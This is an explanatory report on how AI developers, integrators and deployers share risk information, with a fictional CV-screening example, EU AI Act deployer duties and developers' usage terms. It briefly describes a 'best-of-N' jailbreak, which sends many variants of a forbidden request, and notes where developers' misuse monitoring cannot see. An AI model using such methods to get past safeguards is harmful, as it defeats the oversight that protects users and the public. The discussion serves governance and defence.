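# What deployers of AI models owe the developers, and how their risk reports reach developers and change the models

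## Who builds, sells and uses an AI model, and what each of them knows

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of data, that can perform many tasks, such as summarising a document, writing code or answering a customer's question. A small number of companies train the most capable models. Far more organisations use them, usually inside another product. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, says in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* that most models reach people through applications and services, many of them from ordinary businesses. The company that trained a model therefore tends to have no contact with the people the model's output affects.

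Before a business can use a model, the company that builds or sells it may require the business to accept rules on its use, describe its plans, or sign a statement that certain safeguards are in place. Reports of faults go, or should go, back to the developer, because the business that notices a fault can rarely change the model itself.

### The chain, and an example

A *developer* trains a model and supplies it to others. An *integrator* builds a product on someone else's model. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its own customers. An *affected person* is someone the system produces output for or about. This person often has no contract with any of the other three.

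For example, a retailer in the EU might buy a screening tool from a software firm because it gets more job applications than its recruiters can read. The tool sends each CV, with a set of instructions, to a model that an AI company trained and runs, then turns the answer into a short summary and a score. A recruiter works through the applications from the highest score down. Here the AI company is the developer, the software firm is the integrator, the retailer is the deployer, and the applicants are the affected persons.

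The case is fictional, but the use is ordinary. Cohere begins its own chart of potential harms with nearly the same one, summarising CVs for managers who make hiring decisions. It rates both the likelihood and the severity of a discriminatory outcome as high.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses different terms for the same companies, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. A "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The AI company in the example is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The software firm is the provider of an AI system, and also a "downstream provider", because it integrates a model into that system. The retailer is a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. People who use AI privately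 are not deployers. Article 3 has no term for the applicant.

Staff at the software firm might well say that they "deploy" the model, but in the Act's terms the firm provides a system and the retailer deploys it. A company can also hold both roles. If the retailer had its own programmers build the tool and put it into service under the retailer's name, the retailer would be both provider and deployer, with the legal duties of each.

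### Who knows what

Most older AI systems were built for a single use. A bank that wanted to decide on loans collected loan data and trained a loan model, so anyone who understood the model also understood its use. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) explains that understanding a general-purpose model no longer means understanding its use. In the paper, the IBM researchers split an AI application into six parts, each with its own risks: the broad domain (such as hiring), the specific use, the context in which people work with the output, the training data, the model, and the prompt, which is the text that goes into the model. They think it unlikely that people in any one role know enough about the whole application.

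In the screening case, the AI company knows the model, its own test results and the training data, which developers usually keep private. It also sees how many customers use the model, which nobody further down the chain can. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a "best-of-N" attack, alongside espionage and extortion campaigns. In a best-of-N attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A single request may look ordinary, and the pattern appears only when automated checks compare many of them.

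The AI company knows almost nothing about what happens after its model gives an answer. It may process the full text of a CV and of the summary, but it does not learn that the recruiter stopped after the first forty names, or that the best person for the job was 212th on the list.

The software firm sits between the model's developer and the retailer. It wrote the instructions that the model receives with every CV, and it may have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. A fault can come from those instructions or that training as easily as from the original model. If the firm sells to several retailers, it also hears complaints from more than one.

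The retailer knows the job, the applicants and how its recruiters use the score. It can compare scores with interviews and, later, with how well the new staff perform. It knows much less about the model. Piorkowski and colleagues note that organisations which acquire a model often have to rely on only the supplier's documentation, white papers and public benchmark results, and that a benchmark that measures bias in general may reveal little about bias in a particular use.

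*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, acknowledges that deployers such as the retailer can also cause harmful bias. It therefore gives deployers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools, a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The retailer could use it to check whether its tool marks down applicants from one ethnic group. The AI company could not easily run that check, since it has neither the sensitive data nor the hiring results.

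The applicant may be the only person who could notice that a summary left out a diploma, but will probably never see the summary.

### What the developer sees under five supply arrangements

How much the developer can observe depends heavily on how the model reaches the customer.

| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts and answers | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own interface | The developer, commonly for up to 30 days | Content, mostly through automated checks, and patterns across requests and customers |
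| The same interface with zero data retention | Not the developer, once the answer has gone out (with exceptions) | Results of automated checks, traditionally on one request at a time |
| A cloud reseller | The cloud company, if it runs the service | No stored content, unless the developer runs the service itself |
| A private installation | The customer | Nothing of the use, though it knows the customer |
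| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Nothing, and often not even who runs it |

The developer's own interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Anthropic's policy for its ordinary models is less clear. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says that it does not retain conversation content by default. For its strongest models, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention since June 9, 2026, on every platform that offers them.

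Anthropic monitors retained conversations mostly with software. By default, none of its employees can read them, and a person gets access only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. In the screening case, the AI company's customer is the software firm, so its records may show one busy account and no sign of the retailer behind it. Anthropic lets customers send it profiles of their own end customers, but it relies on them to do so.

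Zero data retention is a contract setting under which the developer does not keep the customer's inputs and outputs. However, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may hold flagged content for up to two years. More importantly, the setting limits the developer's ability to detect patterns across requests. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

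Both companies now offer a way around this. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated systems to look for patterns in content that stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content behind it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, flags go straight to the customer, and no review by Anthropic staff is required. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells customers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff." Under both schemes, the developer's software can still detect a pattern, but the customer holds the evidence a human investigator would want.

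When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, which company processes the data depends on the version bought. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data, and anything it retains stays in its environment. Amazon and Google also offer versions for which Anthropic is the processor, and Anthropic's usual rules apply to those. According to a February reply on the forum Microsoft Q&A (2025), Microsoft's Azure cloud stores data from its OpenAI models for up to 30 days, and OpenAI cannot access it. A forum reply may be wrong or out of date, so customers should check the current contract.

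When a customer installs Cohere's models privately, on its own machines or in its private cloud, Cohere has no access to the customer's data or computing environment. Cohere monitors for malicious prompts only where it has direct visibility, and it works with these customers to make sure they understand that monitoring is their responsibility. It still provides security fixes, including for vulnerabilities that customers find, by updating the software packages in which it ships its models.

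A developer knows least about how its model is used when others run it from downloaded weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer that publishes its weights, or loses them in a leak, is in effect unable to shut down the systems that others build with them. If the software firm had built its tool on downloaded weights, the AI company might never have learned that the tool existed.

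Even a developer with the fullest of these views would probably miss the fault that matters most to the retailer's applicants, which is that the tool scores good applicants too low. Developers built this monitoring to catch misuse. Anthropic's safeguards, for example, check for activity such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for stolen credentials. When the tool underrates an applicant, the request is legitimate and the answer is polite, so a misuse classifier has nothing to flag.

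### Why conditions go down and reports go up

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In the screening case, different companies have different parts of the information needed to estimate that risk.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that the AI company's tests show its model leaving out a relevant qualification in 0.5 per cent of CV summaries, and that the retailer receives 60,000 applications a year. The retailer should then expect about 300 faulty summaries a year, if the test CVs resemble its applicants' CVs. The AI company cannot tell whether these errors would lose applicants a chance of a job or only cause small annoyances, because that depends on whether recruiters open the full CV. The retailer can find out. If it then discovers that most of the 300 applicants have foreign diplomas, the fault could lie in the model, the software firm's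 instructions or the retailer's own job description, and one customer's records will seldom show which. The AI company could run the same CVs through the model on its own, or look for the same error elsewhere, provided that someone sends it the examples.

Developers set terms for those further down the chain because they have to act before they know how a model will be used, and they cannot list and test every use in advance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge existing methods for anticipating misuse immature, since what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the systems around it. Where developers can see less of the use, they tend to hand over more of the monitoring. OpenAI, for example, requires prior approval for zero data retention, and customers who enable it become responsible for making sure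 that their users follow OpenAI's policies. This arrangement is reasonable for a bank with a large security department, but it is a weaker safeguard when the customer is a small software firm with nobody to monitor its users.

Reports go up the chain to developers for the opposite reason. The most explicit guidance on this is the Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues, which is voluntary and written mainly for developers. Its basic rule is that each party should take on the risk work for which it has the information and the ability to act, or has substantially more of either than others in the chain. Under the profile, developers should do the testing that needs direct access to the model or its training data, and should share what they know about risk factors, incidents and near misses (failures that could have caused serious harm but did not). Integrators and deployers should establish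 the context of their own use, ask the developer for information they lack, and report critical vulnerabilities, biases and incidents to it.

Barrett and colleagues also count integrators among a model's "users", together with the people who use the finished product. A developer that counts only the people typing into its own chatbot as users will collect feedback from them and hear little about hiring tools built on its model. Integrators usually have the most direct contact with end users in a given setting, so the profile advises developers to give integrators a way to send feedback, and to provide one for end users and others too.

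Barrett and colleagues ask integrators and deployers to report problems that would have a high impact on *other* integrators and deployers, but the retailer would struggle to judge that because it sees no other customer's results. A run of odd scores for applicants with foreign diplomas could come from a quirk of its own job adverts or from a fault in every hiring tool that uses the model, and the retailer can't tell which from its own results alone.

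## Which legal duties fall on a deployer, and from when

The AI Act puts few duties on the retailer in the screening example today, but will put many more on it from 2 December 2027. Those duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them, only came into force on 27 July 2026, so advice written before that summer often gives the old date.

A company that wants to read the law itself needs the amended text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act with additions in green and deletions in red. In a copy without the colours, the old and new versions of an article can appear one after the other as if both were law. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, is a safer source for checking a doubtful passage.

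### Role, use and date

To find out which legal duties apply, a company has to establish its role, classify the use and check the date. It should do this separately for each AI system it uses.

The Act covers any deployer in the EU, such as the retailer, and deployers elsewhere if the system's output is for use in the EU. It would therefore cover an American chain that screened applicants for its shop in Lyon from an office in Ohio.

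Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. For recruitment, the list includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates." The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. The same model would not be high-risk if the retailer used it to summarise sales figures.

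A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only prepares for a human assessment. This exception never covers a system that profiles people, so the software firm probably could not rely on it by arguing that its score merely prepares the recruiter's decision. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, including performance at work, and a suitability score fits that definition closely. The exception might cover software that only sorted applications by shop.

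The supplier makes this judgement first. If it decides its tool is not high-risk, it must document its reasons before selling the tool and register the tool in an EU database. According to Cooley (2026), also a law firm, the Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in a simpler form. A retailer that doubts its supplier's classification should ask to see those reasons.

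Official guidance on classifying high-risk AI is late. The Act required it by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, says the final version is planned for the end of 2026, so a company should check whether the Commission has adopted it. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) notes. The draft also says that separate guidelines will cover the duties of providers and deployers. The Commission has already published guidelines on the Act's bans and on its transparency rules. Piñeiro (2026) reported the transparency guidelines on 20 July in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*.

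The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models, with time until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, such as labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
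| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The retailer already has some duties. It must take measures to support AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge its recruiters need to use the tool sensibly. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, which used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Cooley expects companies to have less to prove as a result, though the duty remains. If the retailer added video interviews, one of the bans would prevent it from using software that infers applicants' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Data protection law also applies throughout.

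The retailer's duties also depend on when the tool first went on sale. Under Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the Act's starting date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's recitals on EUR-Lex, if the software firm lawfully sells its tool to even one customer before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the retailer would escape the high-risk duties too. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but there is none for private companies.

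This exemption may cover less than it appears to for tools built on general-purpose models, because suppliers often change those models. If the software firm replaced the underlying model in 2028, a regulator could well call that a significant change in design. The Act does not settle the point, so the retailer should ask for a record of the version it uses and of every change to it.

### What Article 26 requires of the retailer

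Article 26 contains the main list of duties for deployers of high-risk systems. The first is to follow the instructions for use, in which the supplier explains the system's purpose and proper use. If the instructions require a recruiter to open the full CV before rejecting anyone, the retailer is in breach when its recruiter stops after the first forty names and rejects the rest without opening their CVs. Vague instructions make this duty hard for the retailer to follow and for the regulator to enforce.

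The retailer must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must support them. It may decide how to organise this, but a junior recruiter who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score, or who has only thirty seconds for each application, would hardly meet the standard.

A deployer's duty on input data covers only the data it controls. The retailer writes the job description that the tool compares with each CV, and it may supply examples of successful past applications, but it can't choose who applies. The description and any examples must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. Thirty examples from one city-centre shop would be a poor basis for hiring warehouse staff across the country.

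During use, the retailer must monitor the tool according to the instructions, pass relevant information to the supplier, and in some cases stop using the tool and report to the authorities. It has no explicit duty to test for bias. The new Article 4a lets deployers use sensitive data to detect bias but does not require them to look for it. The software firm, as provider, must examine any data it uses to train or test the tool for bias, but only the retailer has the hiring results. The lack of an explicit testing duty is probably the weakest point in the deployer's duties. The software firm could partly close this gap by including a regular bias check in the instructions.

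Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. In the screening case, the software firm may hold all the logs, and the AI company may delete its copies of the prompts and answers after 30 days. The retailer would then break no rule by having no logs, but it would have nothing to examine if an applicant complained in the third month. It can avoid this by agreeing on access to the logs before it signs the contract.

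Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Those workers would include shop assistants whose applications for promotion go through the tool. The retailer must also inform outside applicants, because a separate paragraph requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 26 does not require the retailer to show applicants their score or the summary of their CV.

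Finally, the retailer must cooperate with the authorities. If data protection law requires it to assess the impact of its data processing, it must use the information that the software firm supplies for that assessment.

### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before first use, how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for nearly all the uses in Annex III. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The retailer does not need an assessment for its screening tool, but it would need one if it used AI to decide who could have a store card.

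The assessment describes how, when and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they could suffer. It also covers human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the national authority on a form that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, has to develop. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier. Since the 2026 amendment, where the assessment overlaps with the deployer's data protection assessment, the deployer may also refer to the latter or copy the relevant parts.

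A town council that bought the same screening tool would have to do all this, so an applicant to the town's library would have a protection that an applicant to the retailer lacks, even if the tool made the same mistake with both CVs. The retailer could still carry out the assessment voluntarily, and the list of contents is short enough to be a reasonable template.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

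A provider of a high-risk system has much heavier duties than a deployer, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 25, a deployer can become subject to these duties even if it did not build the system.

One way is for the retailer to put its own name on the tool. The Act would then treat the retailer as the tool's provider, although the two companies can agree in their contract to divide the work differently. Another is to make a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the supplier's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Adjusting a setting described in the instructions should not count, but training the tool further on the retailer's own hiring decisions might.

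The third way is the easiest to fall into by accident. A deployer becomes a provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the retailer cancels the screening tool and has its recruiters paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a ranking. The chatbot's supplier never sold it for hiring. Whether using a system for something new "modifies" its intended purpose is arguable, because the Act defines that purpose by what the supplier specified. The retailer's position would be worse if it wrote standing instructions for the chatbot and told recruiters to use it for every vacancy.

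When a deployer takes over as provider, the original provider must cooperate. The text on EUR-Lex now specifies that this can include providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in a supplier's terms could therefore leave the retailer with all the duties of a provider but no right under this article to the information it needs to fulfil them.

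### What the developer must tell the integrator

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare and keep up to date documentation for companies that intend to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Developers may still protect trade secrets. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

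In the screening case, this information goes from the AI company to the software firm. The retailer has no right to it under Article 53 and depends on the software firm to include the relevant parts in the instructions for use. The firm could easily leave out a warning that the model handles foreign diplomas poorly. The retailer can read the summary of the model's training data that the AI company must also publish, but can learn little from it about how the tool treats CVs.

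The documentation duty does not cover models under a free and open-source licence whose weights and main technical details are public, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is that powerful if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A software firm that builds on a smaller open model may therefore have to find the model's weaknesses on its own.

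For high-risk systems, Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the system's provider and the suppliers of its components, including the model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The software firm could use it to secure test results on CVs, for example. Developers have owed the general documentation since August 2025, but the duty to have a written agreement starts only with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for recruitment.

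### The case for and against the delay

The case for postponing the high-risk duties is that companies could not yet know how to meet them. The Act relies on harmonised standards, technical specifications that turn a general requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into something a company can test, and these were not ready. In the amendment's recitals, the European Union adds that member states were late in setting up their national authorities, and that this made the burden heavier than expected. Cooley describes "genuine legal uncertainty" about how companies could demonstrate compliance, and reports that industry and member states had raised concerns.

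This argument is strong in the software firm's case, because the firm would have had to put its tool through a formal assessment without agreed benchmarks, and perhaps repeat the work once the standards arrived.

The argument for delay is weaker for the retailer, which needs no technical standard to tell applicants about a tool, keep its logs or give a recruiter the authority to overrule it. But a deployer must also use and monitor the tool according to the supplier's instructions, and those will be better once the supplier has its own duties. The EU could have started the simplest duties on time and postponed the rest.

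The delay also harms applicants. On the made-up figures used earlier, the retailer would screen about 80,000 applications in the extra sixteen months and produce about 400 faulty summaries, and the AI Act would not require it to tell anyone that the tool exists. The exemption for older systems could let this continue for years. Opposition to weak enforcement has continued since the amendment passed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act.

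### The United States and South Korea

The best-known American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, apply to large developers. A deployer such as a shop that uses a hiring tool has no duties under them. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

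An American employer may still have duties under other laws. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was closer to the European approach. It required deployers of high-risk systems to manage risks, assess impacts and notify the people affected. The legislature later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The requirements may have changed since the 2024 version, so an employer with applicants in Colorado would need to check the current statute.

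South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services built on it. These companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring. For high-impact systems, they must also manage risks, provide human supervision and keep records. A business that only uses someone else's product appears to count as a user under the law's definitions. In a Korean version of the screening case, most of these duties would therefore fall on the software firm and few, if any, on the retailer.

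## What developers make customers accept before use

The large developers all make customers accept rules on what they may do with a model, with stricter conditions for only some uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires human review and disclosure when customers use its models in decisions about jobs, loans or medical treatment. OpenAI checks the identity and purpose of customers who want its models for advanced security work.

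No large developer appears to require ordinary customers to follow its own set procedure for identifying, rating and reducing risks, or to provide a written risk assessment or an outside audit.

| Condition | What the customer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Agree to the rules when signing up | The general terms of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Set safeguards for named uses | Put specified controls in place, usually without sending proof | Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses |
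| Attestation of identity and purpose | Apply, sign statements and wait for approval | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
| Risk assessment | Send the developer a written assessment of the planned use | None found for ordinary customers |
| Outside audit | Have an independent body examine the use | None found for ordinary customers |

### Accepting a usage policy

A business can accept a usage policy with almost no effort. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a company that signs up also accepts the usage policies and any other written policies that OpenAI provides. The person who signs up declares that they have the authority to bind the company. The company does not have to describe what it plans to do with the model.

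Anthropic's policy covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including the end users of products that other companies build on Claude. If the AI company in the screening case were Anthropic, the policy would cover both the software firm and the retailer. It also applies when a customer buys the model through a cloud company, as *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes for customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud.

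The retailer has no contract with the AI company, though, and has probably agreed only to the software firm's terms. The AI company's practical remedy is therefore to suspend the software firm's account, which would also cut off every other retailer that uses the tool. This gives the software firm a good reason to copy the AI company's rules into its own contracts. Before signing, the retailer should ask which AI company's policy applies and read it.

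Most of Anthropic's policy is a list of prohibitions on uses such as weapons, fraud and malware. Several of these prohibitions could affect a personnel department. Customers may not use the models to discriminate on protected grounds such as ethnicity, to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, or to track a person's communications without consent. Cornelißen notes that the ban on tracking also covers old logs and chat histories, so a product that analyses individual employees' messages needs a sound basis in consent or law.

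Developers can change these rules quickly. Anthropic published its current usage policy on 8 October 2026 and, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), put it into effect five weeks later, on 12 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared it with the September 2025 version and found that Anthropic now reserves the right to restrict customers if it suspects a violation, rather than only if it learns of one. Anthropic also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access.

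Acting on suspicion makes sense when waiting for proof would let a hacking campaign continue. It is harder on a software firm whose only product stops working if it loses its account. The policy itself has no procedure for contesting a suspicion, so such a firm should find out in advance how to appeal.

### Anthropic's safeguards for high-risk uses

Anthropic requires customers to do two extra things for recommendations about individuals in 11 areas: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status.

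A qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation before the customer acts on it or gives it to someone as advice. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, any licence the law requires for the work, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer also remains responsible for its accuracy.

The customer must also tell the individual clearly that AI helped produce the advice or decision, but doesn't have to name Anthropic or Claude.

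Different safeguards apply when a model controls machinery that could injure someone. If the retailer let Claude drive a forklift in its warehouse, a qualified operator would have to be able to stop the forklift at any time, and the forklift would have to stop or stay in a safe state if it lost its connection to Anthropic. The forklift's own controller would have to limit its speed, whatever instructions the model sent.

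The retailer might have escaped the requirements for recommendations under the previous policy. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, preserved the old wording, which limited the requirements to "specific consumer-facing use cases." Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that they did not cover interactions between businesses. A software firm selling to a retailer's recruiters could have argued that its product was business to business, although the applicants were not businesses and Anthropic gave employment as an example of a high-risk use.

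The old disclosure rule, in the text ConductAtlas recorded, was even narrower and applied when a customer presented the model's output directly to individuals or consumers. Applicants never see the summary or score, so the retailer would have had a strong case that it didn't have to tell them anything.

The current policy does not limit its requirements to consumer-facing uses. Its entry for employment begins with screening, ranking, advancing or rejecting candidates. The retailer's tool ranks candidates by score, so the requirements apply to it.

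None of the policy's exclusions readily covers the retailer's tool. Anthropic exempts internal summaries that are not themselves the final recommendation. This might cover a tool that only summarised CVs and left them in order of arrival, but the retailer's tool also gives a score. Anthropic also exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgement about the individual. A filter that removed applicants who had ticked "no" beside "forklift licence" could qualify, but scoring general suitability requires judgement. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, need no human review, but this exemption does not extend to hiring, so a recruiter must review even the candidates the tool recommends for interview.

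The recruiter who stops after the first forty names would break the rule on review. Ranking an applicant 212th is in effect a recommendation against an interview, and nobody has reviewed that recommendation. If a meaningful review took three minutes, reviewing the 60,000 applications in the made-up example would take 3,000 hours a year, the work of nearly two full-time recruiters. That could remove much of the saving the retailer bought the tool for.

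According to Cornelißen, Anthropic says that the duties have not changed and that the policy now specifies when they apply. For hiring tools, this understates the difference, because an applicant who never sees the model's output must now be told that AI was involved, which the old disclosure rule did not clearly require.

Anthropic's condition also applies more than a year before the AI Act's duty to inform applicants, which starts on 2 December 2027, and it has no exemption for tools already on sale. But an applicant probably can't enforce a contract between other companies, and may not know that it exists. Anthropic would also struggle to enforce the condition, because it can't see whether a recruiter opened the CV. The software firm could make compliance much more likely by designing the tool so that recruiters have to open a CV before rejecting it.

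Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as updated in December 2024, similarly bans automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in areas such as employment, unless a human supervises them.

### OpenAI's terms for security work

A model that can find security holes can help owners fix them or criminals exploit them. OpenAI therefore limits what its models will do by default, and relaxes these limits for vetted customers through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, argues that a customer's obligations should increase as the model becomes more capable or more permissive. The obligations it lists are identity checks, legal attestations, security commitments, abuse reporting and monitoring.

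In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use it with more precise safeguards, for work such as analysing malware. A smaller group could use a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for tasks such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A company could not get access to that model just by paying for it.

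To apply, a company describes itself and its planned use on a form, then goes through an identity check that includes a government-issued document. OpenAI has to approve the application. The terms OpenAI published in August 2026 contain six clauses, with additions for government work.

In the opening clause, the customer guarantees that the answers in its application are correct "in all respects" and promises to report material changes. A false answer, or a failure to report that an answer is out of date, is a material breach of both these terms and the customer's main contract with OpenAI. The employee who signs the form attests only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after proper enquiries. The customer's guarantee has no such qualification, so an honest mistake by the employee could still put the customer in breach.

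OpenAI then limits access to approved uses, which must be legitimate, defensive and authorised. The customer may give access only to its own personnel, who must also follow OpenAI's general usage policies.

The third clause bans "cyber abuse", a term that includes unauthorised access, theft of login details, destructive software and help for sanctioned organisations. It allows legitimate research into the same subjects. A specialist may analyse malware, for example, but may not provide practical help for an attack or target a live system without permission.

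The clause on credentials covers the account, access keys and user names that OpenAI has approved. The customer must restrict them to staff who need them, and is responsible for everything anyone does with them. The customer may not share or resell access without OpenAI's written consent, and must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorised access or a use outside the approved purposes. This duty concerns misuse by people, so a security team that found that the model regularly missed a serious vulnerability would not have to report it under this clause.

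The fifth clause lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary for the safety or security of its services or business. It can suspend access without a refund, ask for more documents, or make continued access depend on new requirements. A customer that passed the initial checks could therefore later have to adopt an assessment framework or lose access. OpenAI has published no such requirement, but it could introduce one without renegotiating the contract.

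The last of the six is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose a customer's employee gives an access key to a friend, who uses it to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital claims €3 million from OpenAI. The customer would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and whatever OpenAI owed the hospital. Any limit on liability in the customer's main contract, such as a cap at one year's fees, would not apply. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to an indemnity are exempt.

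Government customers and their contractors may use their version of the programme only for defensive work that supports an approved government mission, environment or piece of infrastructure. A defence contractor could not use that access to protect its own offices or develop a commercial product.

By late November 2026, OpenAI had renamed the application form *Request Daybreak Access*. The new form's terms may differ from the August terms, so a company that applies should read them.

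These terms are most likely to work where OpenAI can check or enforce them itself, as with the applicant's identity, the list of approved accounts and the power to end access. The statement of purpose is weaker because an employee can depart from it the next day. OpenAI acknowledges on the form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

The terms also bar customers from building the special access into a product or offering it to their own customers. OpenAI therefore deals directly with the organisation that uses the model, which avoids the main difficulty of the screening case. These terms would rule out a hiring tool like the one in that case, because the software firm sells it to retailers.

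Other developers have comparable programmes. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let customers apply for adjusted safeguards in those fields, and each programme has its own eligibility criteria. Since 2022, Microsoft has required customers to apply and state their intended use before they can access its facial recognition service.

This kind of vetting would do little to protect job applicants. The retailer is who it claims to be, and hiring shop assistants is a legitimate purpose, but its tool could still underrate people with foreign diplomas. Somebody has to test the tool to find that out.

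### Who asks for an assessment

The closest Anthropic comes to asking customers for an assessment is in its rules on machinery. Customers who connect its models to hardware "should" consider what could go wrong, how badly it could affect people, and how much control they would keep. In the policy, Anthropic does not ask them to send it the result.

Cohere relies more on its customers' own judgement. Its framework lists customer-led testing, along with Cohere's own evaluations and outside security tests, among the ways it checks that risks are under control. Cohere also gives customers settings called Safety Modes. A company might choose the "strict" mode for its staff to prevent profanity, explicit content and violence, or the "contextual" mode for educational work on violent historical events.

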